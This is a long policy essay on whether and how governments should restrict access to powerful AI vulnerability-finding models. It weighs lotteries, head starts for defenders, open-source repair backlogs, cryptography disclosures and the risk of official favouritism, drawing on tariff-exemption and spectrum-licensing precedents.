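The case for a ban is stronger if the tool is expensive. Suppose it costs each firm 15 to use. A firm that buys it alone gets 70 instead of 50. If its rival already has the tool, the firm gets 45 with it and 25 without it. Each firm therefore buys the tool whatever the other does, and both end up with 45, whereas under a ban both would get 50.

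Fred Hirsch, the economist who coined the term "positional good", thought this sort of waste was common. As Tyssedal explains, Hirsch used the term for goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as leadership jobs. When more people compete for these jobs, they spend longer in education to get jobs that once required less schooling.

A ban that makes both firms better off is not levelling down. But these payoffs leave out the clients, who may get better inspections because both firms bought the tool. If the clients gain more than 10 in total, the ban does more harm than good. A ban makes more sense when the competitors' extra effort produces little for anyone else.

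#### When a ban leaves the losers where they were

Tyssedal thinks Brighouse and Swift were wrong to claim that levelling down a positional good generally helps the people who have less of it. He imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If those three lose some of their education but still have the most, they still get the jobs. If everyone ends up with the same education, employers have to fill the same three jobs in some other way, and nobody knows in advance whether the new method will help the people who lost before.

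The same could happen with AI. Suppose ten firms compete for three large contracts, and officials give a model to the three biggest firms, which would have won anyway. Taking the model away would not help the other seven. In the two-firm example, a ban helps the rival only because the firms were equal before one of them got the tool. Officials and developers tend to give access first to large, well-known organisations, so Tyssedal's example may often be closer to what happens.

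His argument is weaker when a competition has no fixed number of winners. Clients may divide their work among many firms, and a firm that falls slightly behind may lose only a few of them. Narrowing the gap could then win some of those clients back, even if the firms' ranking stayed the same.

### Which uses resemble which case

Few uses of AI fit either case perfectly, but many are clearly closer to one than the other. Selling inspections resembles the case of the two firms, as does drafting arguments for a lawsuit, writing messages for an election campaign or applying for a research grant, at least when the total funding is fixed. In each, someone who gets the model may take something that someone else would otherwise have had.

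A hospital that repairs its own patient-record software is more like the laboratory, and so is a bank that checks the code behind its accounts. A safer bank may attract a few customers from other banks, but most of the benefit goes to the customers it already has. Even protection can be partly positional, though, because an intruder who will take any hospital's records will look for the weakest target. If one hospital becomes harder to attack, the intruder may move on to the next.

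Some uses help people who don't have the model. If the laboratory develops a vaccine, the bystander might rise from 50 to 60. If the model were then withdrawn, the laboratory would lose 30 and the bystander 10. Repairing Linux is similar if the repairs reach people without access. In these cases, the bystander should want the laboratory to have the model, and a ban meant to treat people without access fairly would harm them.

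An organisation may use a model for several kinds of purpose. A laboratory may use one both to cure patients and to beat another laboratory to a patent. Brighouse notes that an unfair competition may leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. Scientists at the laboratory that loses the patent, for example, might later need the drug. A rule that treated every use of a model as a race would therefore give up many benefits that leave nobody worse off. Officials could instead ask what an applicant wants to do with the model, and who, if anyone, would be worse off as a result.

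### Drawing lots

A lottery treats people equally without refusing them all. If 1,000 qualified organisations compete for 100 places, drawing names gives each a one-in-ten chance.

Broome's theory explains why this might be fair. As Kirkpatrick and Eastwood summarise it, he holds that people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When people with equal claims can't have equal shares, they can at least have equal chances, which Broome treats as a partial substitute for the good. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby 2014) gives chances a smaller role, counting them only after the state has made the outcome itself as fair as possible.

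Fairness is not the only consideration, though that ordering might seem to favour a ban because everyone gets the same outcome when nobody gets the model. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He thinks tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. By similar reasoning, a state might give the maintainers of Linux a place without a lottery, and it should prefer a lottery to a ban if the winners would do a lot of good.

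A coin toss would also be better for the two firms on average than a ban, since each would have an even chance of getting 85 or 25, an average of 55, compared with 50 under the ban. A firm that couldn't survive at 25 might still prefer the ban. The state could reduce that risk by letting the firms take turns having access every few months, so that neither fell too far behind.

Lotteries work badly when some applicants are dangerous, because their impartiality gives thieves the same chance as hospitals. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 organisations are fronts for thieves. A draw for 100 places would admit one of them on average, and would have about a 65% chance of admitting at least one.

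Giving suspicious applicants worse odds doesn't solve the problem. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the weights that Broome's theory requires, even when the only question is how strong each person's claim is. How dangerous an applicant is, moreover, is separate from the strength of their claim. A hospital with poor security has a strong claim to the model but could still let an intruder use it. A known thief has no claim that justifies even a 1% chance of access, because the people he might rob haven't agreed to that risk. Officials who want to use a lottery therefore still have to judge which applicants are dangerous and exclude them before drawing names.

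### Rivals in the same contest

A state has fewer alternatives to equal access in an election. Suppose a government gives one candidate a model that writes unusually persuasive messages. The other candidate may lose votes she would otherwise have won, and money can't compensate her for losing the election. A coin toss would give both candidates an equal chance at the model, but voters would still hear a much better case from one side. The government should let both candidates use the model or neither, and if one of them can't be trusted with it, neither should have it.

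Lawsuits are similar, especially when the state is a party. If prosecutors could use a model to find weaknesses in a defendant's case but the defence had no access to it, the government would have favoured itself in a contest against one of its own citizens. The defendant could reasonably demand that both sides have the model or that the prosecutors give it up.

Here the all-or-nothing principle is persuasive, but it applies only to the rivals in a contest, so both candidates could use the model while the anonymous applicant went without. The principle is weaker for firms competing for clients, because the state can often limit how the favoured firm uses the model or make it compensate its rivals. A firm that could get access by fixing its own poor security also has less reason to demand that a careful competitor go without. The hospital that wants to repair its own software takes nothing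 from the people who are refused, so their exclusion is no reason to refuse the hospital.

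## Whether a head start protects the people left out

Defenders of selective access say that a security firm left out will be safer because the people who maintain its software get the model first. If the firm isn't safer, it has gone without a useful tool and got nothing in return.

The promise depends on the head start, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. In that time, defenders have to find a flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix, and users have to install it. The hospital isn't protected until it installs the fix, which its one security employee may have to do by hand.

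### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Some invented numbers show how much the steps can vary. Suppose a model finds one serious flaw in each of three products: a web browser, a volunteer-maintained component that many other programs reuse, and a hospital's patient-record software. Suppose also that attackers get a comparable model after 26 weeks.

| Weeks needed to | Browser | Volunteer-run component | Patient-record software |
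|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check and report it | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Write and test a repair | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Install the repair | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 5 | 29 | 32 |

The browser's users are safe from this flaw with 21 weeks to spare, but the hospital is exposed for six weeks. Restricting the model for six more weeks would protect the hospital if the restriction kept attackers away. Helping the hospital install the repair six weeks sooner would work just as well, without making the security firm wait longer for the model.

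Some outsiders get nothing from the head start, however long it lasts. The firm's clients may run websites with code that nobody else uses, so no maintainer of shared software will look at it. When attackers get comparable tools, these clients will be as vulnerable as they were on the first day, and the firm will have had no chance to check their code with one.

### The Firefox repairs

The best evidence that outsiders can benefit comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to examine the browser's code and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called this an extraordinary number. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had led to 22 fixes.

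Anyone who updates Firefox, including the hospital and the anonymous individual, gets the repairs without having to apply to anyone. The steps were short because Mozilla controls the code, employs people to repair it, and can send updates straight to users.

The jump from 22 to 271 is only a rough measure of how much better Mythos is. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older model found its 22 flaws in only two weeks of work. Mozilla also considered its own supporting tools central to the later result. The older model was useful too. Mozilla rated 14 of its 22 finds as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. And a count of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented, since attackers might never have found most of these flaws.

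### The repair backlog

Much of the software that everyone depends on has no organisation like Mozilla behind it. Volunteers often maintain open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Anthropic reported that the reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

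Checking takes time, and so does writing a report that a busy volunteer can use. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%.

Maintainers may still fix more of the other 94%. The software industry usually gives them 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many of these reports were much newer than that. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. They seem to have started with the more dangerous flaws. By Anthropic's estimate, 530 of the disclosed flaws were of high or critical severity, and maintainers had fixed 75 of those (14%), compared with 22 of the remaining 1,066 (2%).

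But Anthropic admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Later figures suggest that this was a large part of the explanation. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed more than three times as many flaws.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
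| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a repair doubled, but the number without one tripled. Because Anthropic kept reporting new flaws, the doubled share doesn't show much about how many of those reported by May were repaired. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws it had disclosed by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws, more than five months later and well past the 90 days. The true share is probably lower, since some repairs must have been for newer reports.

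This calculation could be too pessimistic if maintainers fixed many flaws without announcing it, or if the May total counted some flaws twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

Anthropic's estimate that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average may also understate the delay, because it presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been repaired yet.

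Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had repaired so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. It now publishes those details when the disclosure period ends, so others can check at least some of its claims.

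When Anthropic's count stood at 421 repairs, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. It also noted that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings, and expected more of them to go out of date as other people found the same flaws. Findings that Anthropic hasn't reported don't help the hospital, and if a maintainer can find a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting in a queue, an attacker might find it too.

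Repair went much faster where companies fixed their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a product that uses one of Anthropic's publicly available models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic was promoting the product and gave no breakdown by severity, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 97. But Anthropic's explanation, that a company with its own programmers doesn't have to wait for a volunteer, is plausible.

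### How quickly others catch up

The length of the head start depends on which capability attackers need. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos Preview through two simulated multi-step attacks, and Anthropic said Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. But Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that on one such simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be luck.

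Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, was writing in mid-June, about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He also pointed to two new Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, though he didn't claim they had matched Mythos.

Other developers may also learn from the leading models directly. In September, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were using answers from American frontier models on an industrial scale to train their own. Limiting who can query a model might slow this a little.

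If Anthropic was right in June that rivals were 6 to 12 months away, its first partners, who started in April, would have a total head start of about 8 to 14 months. That is plenty for a browser, but the figures up to November suggest that it may not be enough for a volunteer-run project with a long queue of reports.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, helps explain why estimates of the gap differ. He told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, but that models released in 2025 were already better at it than people. Mythos was mainly better at working through very large programs for hours and showing how an attacker could exploit the flaws it found. So the head start may have been very short for simple flaws and longer for flaws that take a lot of computing to find. Palo Alto Networks reportedly spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its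 own code, which few criminals or small firms could afford.

### The cost to defenders

Stamos organised the security experts' open letter against the June order. Like Anthropic, he argued that other models, some of them Chinese, could already do what the reported weakness allowed. Attackers therefore lost little, while hospitals and utilities lost a good tool. (Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in access to such tools.)

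Krikorian argues more broadly that openness has consistently favoured defenders, because there are more of them and they coordinate better. He accepts that a restriction can provide "friction and time", but denies that this makes anyone safe. He sees the real danger as the underfunded code that so many systems depend on, and says the order kept Mythos from people who could have helped repair it.

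Both men are persuasive about the June order, which gave defenders no head start because they lost the models too and couldn't use the time for repairs. The two men's argument is weaker against a programme that gives maintainers a model while keeping it from the public. Krikorian himself says that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort through reports and repair flaws. Giving Mythos to thousands more people might therefore have produced more reports for the same tired volunteers, and it would have let attackers search the same code.

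Supporters of restriction can reply that even a few months can matter a great deal, because repairs made in that time last. A four-month head start could have permanent benefits even if every criminal had a comparable model by the fifth month.

Defenders can also use the substitutes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, argues that Mythos didn't justify exceptional controls because competitors were already catching up (EFF also considers the controls a threat to free speech). If so, neither a thief nor a security firm needs Mythos. A restriction protects people less, and harms those it excludes less, when the alternatives are nearly as capable. The excluded lose most when the restricted model is far ahead, which is also when a head start could help them most.

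### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s, the United States tried to keep an advantage in computer security by classing strong encryption software as a munition and restricting it. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first (SAN, 2026).

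Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing. Regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing could finish, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal.

EFF, which fought the encryption controls in court, thinks the June 2026 order repeated the mistake. Encryption protects ordinary people, and a model that finds flaws in their software can protect them too, so in both cases the government kept a means of defence from people who had done nothing wrong. But the case for restricting encryption was weaker, because a criminal with a flaw-finding model may be able to break into a hospital rather than just hide a message.

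The encryption controls also gave nobody time to repair anything. Officials largely wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and a restriction with that aim has no natural end because there will always be more messages to read. A head start at least gives defenders a job they can finish, and officials who restrict an AI model should be able to say what that job is.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

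On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Cryptography is the mathematics behind encryption and the digital signatures that prove a message or software update is genuine. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed.

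Neither the agencies nor the companies considered this an immediate threat to the public. But the joint statement that the NSA published said it was inevitable that such capabilities would be widely used, including by criminals and foreign adversaries. The companies are therefore keeping their methods and the details secret while organisations switch to post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians designed post-quantum cryptography to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it relies on different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

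This is the strongest current case for telling some people and not others. The remedy is public, so outsiders can protect themselves without knowing what the models found. A hospital can ask its suppliers for post-quantum encryption, just as a patient can take a vaccine without knowing how to grow the virus. The security firm can't protect its clients this way, because it needs Mythos itself to look for flaws in their code.

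Mozilla can fix a mistake in Firefox by sending everyone an update, but a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method affects every product that relies on it, so a single repair wouldn't be enough. Publishing the details now would let attackers target all of those products before most owners had time to replace them.

Secrecy has drawbacks for outsiders even here. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. Two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Readers could easily have thought the warning was about that research and concluded that the recommended replacement was the problem.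 The companies did not say the two were unrelated until 5 December.

The official advice also leaves gaps. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that commonly protect websites and software. But the agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. A hospital with a small budget can't tell from this advice which of its systems to replace first.

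Some companies know more. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been briefed. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote in a post that appears in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because its upgrades protect many other people. The agencies also intend to give critical-infrastructure companies the information they need, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The six-person firm will probably have to rely on public guidance, even though it may be advising dozens of small businesses on what to replace.

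The NSA has a conflict of interest here too, since it could use an unrepaired weakness for spying. Nothing public suggests that it is doing so, and its call for everyone to upgrade would make such spying harder. Still, outsiders have a reason to want someone other than the NSA to help decide how long the secrecy lasts.

#### Whether there is enough time

The replacement will take years. A June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, but in the most important systems they must replace the methods that set up encryption keys by 2030 and those used for digital signatures by 2031. Organisations first have to find out where they use the old methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some equipment may need replacing because it can't be updated.

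Cloudflare has reported that post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A medical device that checks its software updates with an old signature method may take much longer to fix.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Their schedule is probably a better guide than the official deadlines to how urgent they think the problem is. If rival laboratories are less than a year behind in this kind of mathematics, as they seem to be in AI generally, some of them could find the same weaknesses during 2027. Attackers might then know about the weaknesses for three years before the 2030 deadline. Rivals could be further behind than that, since a model that is good at programming may be much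 worse at finding new mathematics.

Some of the protection will also come too late, because new encryption can't protect a medical record that somebody copied last year. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

The companies defend their decision to keep testing their models on cryptography by saying that people learn to trust a cryptographic method by trying repeatedly to break it. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This seems right, but if adversaries can make similar discoveries, the secret is unlikely to last.

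### When a head start should end

The head start protected Firefox's users in a way that could justify it to the people it excludes. Many users of volunteer-run software don't have that protection yet, because the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. A bank that uses Mythos only on its own systems protects its customers, which is worth doing, but this gives the security firm no reason to accept being refused access.

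Officials should widen access once attackers can get a comparable model, because a firm without access then faces attackers who have a tool it lacks. Officials would have to judge this separately for each capability. By June there was already a good argument for letting almost anyone use a model to look for individual flaws, while Mythos's ability to work through an enormous program may have justified a longer restriction.

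A head start can also stop being useful before attackers catch up. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, a few more months of exclusive access will protect few people unless somebody pays for more maintainers. Meanwhile, officials could give access to organisations that can fix what they find. The hospital's software supplier has its own programmers, and the security firm can work with clients who own their code, so neither would add much to the volunteer maintainers' backlog.

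A restriction that lasts until the software is safe would never end, because there will always be some flaws left to repair. The 90-day disclosure convention works better because it sets a date in advance, so maintainers know that secrecy won't protect them indefinitely. An AI model could have a similar date, perhaps six months after the first defenders get it. To extend the restriction, officials would have to publish how many repairs users had installed since it began and why they expected more. If they couldn't, access would widen.

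The cryptography findings need a later publication date, since publishing the details in six months could expose people who had no realistic chance to upgrade. But only the details need to stay secret until then. The government could tell everyone now which systems to replace first, even if it can't yet tell them why.

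## Whether officials can choose without favouritism

A head start protects the people left out only if officials give it to the right defenders. Officials might instead give it to their friends, or refuse it to a company that has annoyed them. Researchers can partly test whether officials do this, because the US government has granted enough valuable exceptions case by case to study.

### Exemptions from the tariffs on China

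In July 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports, and by September 2019 the tariffs covered goods worth about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office said it would consider whether the product was available outside China, whether it was strategically important to China, and whether the tariff seriously harmed American interests. It decided these requests without a vote in Congress.

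*U.S.-China Trade*, an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the U.S. trade office had not fully documented how it decided on requests for tariff exclusions. The office refused about 46,000 requests, 87% of the total, and its officials told GAO that no single factor was essential. One file contained nothing to explain the final decision, according to *More Transparency Needed if Section 301 Tariff Exclusion Process Resumes, Report Says*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

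*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether political donations affected which companies won tariff exemptions. It covered 7,015 applications from listed companies, of which the office approved 1,022, or 14.6%. American companies cannot give money directly to federal candidates, but they can sponsor political action committees, which collect donations from employees and others. The study added up what each company's committee gave to Republicans and to Democrats for the 2016 elections, then divided these sums by the company's assets to adjust for its size. Companies could hardly have made these donations to win exemptions, because nobody had announced the tariffs yet.

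A company that gave Republicans about $6 more per $1 million of assets had a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, while one that gave Democrats about $1.75 more per $1 million had a 3.40 point lower chance. Each amount is one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ. For an average application with about a 15% chance of approval, the Republican donations would raise the chance to about 19% and the Democratic donations would lower it to about 11%. Companies that spent more on lobbying also had a higher chance, by 2.15 points.

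The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result. Companies that lobby and donate may get more chances to explain their case to officials, and a well-explained application may deserve approval. But giving money to Democrats should not make a company worse at this. The researchers therefore conclude that the administration rewarded its supporters and punished its opponents.

They also tested whether something other than favouritism could explain the results. They left out companies in Republican states, then companies in the industries that gave Republicans the most, and they controlled for each company's number of employees. The donation results held each time, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in some tests.

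The study still cannot prove that officials looked at donations, because companies that support Republicans may differ from the others in some way that the researchers did not measure. The sample also leaves out private companies, which include nearly all small ones. The researchers say in a brief for the Cato Institute that their findings are specific to a single administration.

The paper also seems to contradict itself. The researchers write that the office virtually never approved products on a list of those strategically important to China, but their breakdown puts 62% of the approved applications in that category. The donation results probably still hold, because they also appear in a version of the analysis that ignores the category. The claim that strategic importance mattered more than anything else is harder to trust.

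Fotak and colleagues estimate that donations and lobbying together led officials to approve about 94 more exemptions than they otherwise would have. That figure is net of companies that lost an exemption because of whom they supported. Most approvals probably didn't depend on politics, but an approval raised a company's market value by about $51 million at the median.

### Exemptions for steel and aluminium

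The same administration ran a second exemption programme, for its tariffs on steel and aluminium, where officials seem to have done better. The Commerce Department posted applications online and let anyone comment, and an inspector general oversaw its work. Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 of these requests and found no relationship between political spending and approval. The decisions followed the stated criteria, such as whether an American producer made a substitute.

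Openness may not be the whole explanation. The department approved almost 89% of the exemption requests in this sample, so an approval gave an applicant little advantage over the others.

Companies outside the sample may have fared worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* reports that by February 2021 the department had granted 170,084 requests and denied 59,134, an approval rate of 74%. This figure and the sample's cover different periods and may treat faulty applications differently, so the gap does not prove that small companies did worse. But officials who ignore donations could still favour applicants with good trade lawyers. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* found that the department had thrown out more than 19,000 of the first 106,000 requests for incorrect or missing information. The department also missed its own deadlines on about three-quarters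 of the requests and took more than a year to decide 841 of them.

Some companies also had private access to officials. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence in the Section 232* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls with interested parties and found no official record of what was discussed. Officials reconsidered several approved requests because an objector asked them to, though the rules allowed no appeals. The inspectors found no evidence that any approval changed. Officials also rewrote one of their internal criteria within days of hearing from an objector.

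The process produced acceptable results, but officials' conduct was far from proper. The openness of the process still helped, because inspectors could compare what officials did with the public file and see what was missing.

The bureau that ran these exemptions also handles export controls, including those on Anthropic in June 2026. It therefore already had experience taking applications in public when the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a list of approved organisations, with no known criteria for choosing them.

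### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

A government can also try to prevent favouritism by taking the choice away from officials. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this for part of the radio spectrum, after decades of choosing licence holders itself. It had to refuse some applicants because two stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other.

In the early 1920s a radio frequency belonged in practice to whoever used it first. A 1927 law replaced this with comparative hearings, in which officials gave the licence to the applicant who would best serve the "public interest". The licence was free and could be worth a fortune, and in theory the public got better programmes in return.

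*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) argues that politicians liked this system because it gave them influence over broadcasters. The First Amendment prevented them from dictating programmes, but a station that held a valuable licence on vague terms would act on their hints. People in the field called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". In 1987, as Congress debated a rule requiring balanced coverage, John Dingell, who chaired the responsible House committee, said that if the rule were repealed he might want broadcasters to pay for their frequencies or lose their protection from competition. Hazlett is an economist who favours auctions, and defenders of the hearings thought that broadcasters owed the public something for a free licence. But he cites research showing that the promised public-interest programmes mostly failed to appear.

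The FCC had to award more than 1,400 mobile phone licences, too many for hearings to handle, and in 1981 Congress let it use lotteries. Applicants could not improve their odds by pleasing an official. But applying cost little compared with what a licence was worth, so firms called "application mills" mass-produced the engineering and financial documents that applicants needed. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, and Hazlett estimates that people wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the contest. Winners could then sell their licences to the companies that wanted to use them.

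In 1993 Congress authorised auctions for most licences outside broadcasting. Winners had to pay roughly what a licence was worth, so speculators lost their easy profit. Winning bids totalled more than $20 billion in less than two years. The Congressional Budget Office judged the auctions fast, efficient and cheap to run.

But some winners could not pay. In one auction, bidders defaulted on $874 million, and some firms that had bought licences on easy credit declared bankruptcy. The FCC had offered this credit to small businesses as part of an effort to keep rich companies from winning everything. Measured by who won, the effort worked, since 484 of the first 608 winners belonged to groups that Congress wanted to help, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

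The average times in the table are the FCC's own.

| Method | Average time | What it improved | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearings | 720 days | Officials could consider how an applicant would use the licence | Vague standards and political pressure |
| Lotteries | 412 days | Influence with officials no longer helped | Mass applications from speculators |
| Auctions | 233 days | Licences went to bidders who valued them, and the public got paid | Winners who could not pay |

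Of the three methods, only the hearings take into account what each applicant is like, so only they could keep a thief away from a dangerous AI model. But they are much too slow. The average hearing lasted longer than the 8 to 14 months' head start that Anthropic's estimates implied for its first partners.

If officials screened applicants before a lottery, they would need checks that an applicant can't prepare for in advance, such as telephoning the owner of the software. When the FCC screened applicants for its lotteries, application mills supplied whatever proof it asked for, and a thief could buy similar paperwork. Officials would also have to forbid winners from selling their access.

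An auction would be worse, since a foreign intelligence service could outbid a hospital. Prices could still divide scarce computing power among applicants who had passed a safety check, but Mythos is the company's product, and the company can set those prices without a government auction.

The FCC also had to turn good applicants away, but a bank and a security firm can use the same model if there is enough computing power. Officials who restrict a model for safety don't have to limit the number of users, so they don't have to rank applicants. They can ask whether each applicant is safe enough, which leaves much less room for favouritism.

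### Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, while recent export controls still barred Anthropic from serving any foreigner, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that OpenAI also expanded its partnerships with organisations in seven other countries and the European Union. The White House did not answer a request for comment on the difference in treatment.

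There are innocent explanations. CyberGym doesn't measure everything that made Mythos alarming, such as its ability to work through a very large program for hours. Officials also seem to have reacted to Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and nobody is known to have given them a similar warning about OpenAI's model. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could produce the same findings, officials either didn't know this or didn't act on it.

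A few days later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi took this as a sign that the policy was not mainly an attempt to cripple Anthropic, though he still expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI. The delays were fairly similar. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch.

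The methods differed more. Anthropic got a legal order with almost no notice, while OpenAI got a request. Timing may explain this, because Fable 5 was already public when officials became alarmed and GPT-5.6 was not. Officials may also have learned from the first episode that a sudden order causes chaos.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is the best reason to suspect that the June order was meant to punish the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which gave officials a motive months before the order. But that motive is weak evidence, because the same officials also had a plausible security reason for the order. By late April, the White House was also looking for a way around its own February ban on Anthropic's technology, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to ruin the company.

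Stan reported that the preview of the unpublished August framework went mainly to big companies. This raises a different suspicion, that officials favour big companies over small ones. It makes sense to first consult the few companies that build frontier models, because the framework depends on their joining it. But this doesn't justify keeping the finished text from everyone else.

### The government as a customer

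One reported reason for the April objection to wider access to Mythos was that new users might slow the government's own work. Government agencies may well deserve priority, since some protect power stations and military networks. But an official who wants fast service for his own agency benefits whenever he refuses access to others.

This conflict of interest is hard to detect from outside. An official who worries about stolen passwords and one who wants more computing power both want a short list of users. If the security firm is refused access, it can't tell which motive was behind the refusal, and an official with both motives may not know either.

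The government also negotiates contracts with the companies whose releases it can delay. It could offer quick approval to a company that lowers its price or drops a condition on military use. There is no public evidence of such a bargain, but thezvi expected officials to use early access as leverage for other things.

Governments have ordinary ways to guard against favouritism. An agency that needs guaranteed computing power can pay for it through a public contract, as a large company would. A separate office that has no use for the model itself can decide which applicants are safe. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the government may get a model before anyone else and then help to choose who gets it next.

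### Favouritism and the opportunity for it

The public evidence doesn't show that officials in 2026 favoured OpenAI, punished Anthropic or turned away small firms for bad reasons. The suspicious facts all have plausible innocent explanations, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern. The tariff study is a reason to worry that officials may show favouritism, but it isn't evidence that they did so with AI.

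The opportunity for favouritism is much clearer. Officials could choose users without known criteria, reasons or appeals, which fails every part of the five-part test for fair licensing. Under Pettit's idea of non-domination, this power wrongs companies even if nobody abuses it, because they are still subject to it.

In the tariff study, about three-quarters of the applications from companies that had donated to politicians came from companies that gave to both parties. Fotak and colleagues think companies may do this partly because of the threat of retaliation. If so, companies spend money to protect themselves from officials who may never have threatened them. An AI company might similarly keep quiet about a bad policy, or agree to a contract it dislikes, even if no official had threatened it.

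The remedy still depends on whether favouritism occurred. If officials refused the security firm because its owner had donated to the wrong party, the government should reverse the decision and discipline the officials. If they could have refused it for that reason but didn't, the government should limit their power with published standards and appeals, though the refusal itself may be sound.

### Whether improvised choices become rules

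Defenders of the 2026 arrangements can reply that a government can't write good rules for a technology that appeared last month, and that officials learn what the rules should cover by making the first decisions. This argument has some support. The administration went from a sudden letter to a finished framework in less than two months, and Anthropic went from invitations to published requirements in about six. Even thezvi, who thought the June policy was terrible, expected something more formal within months.

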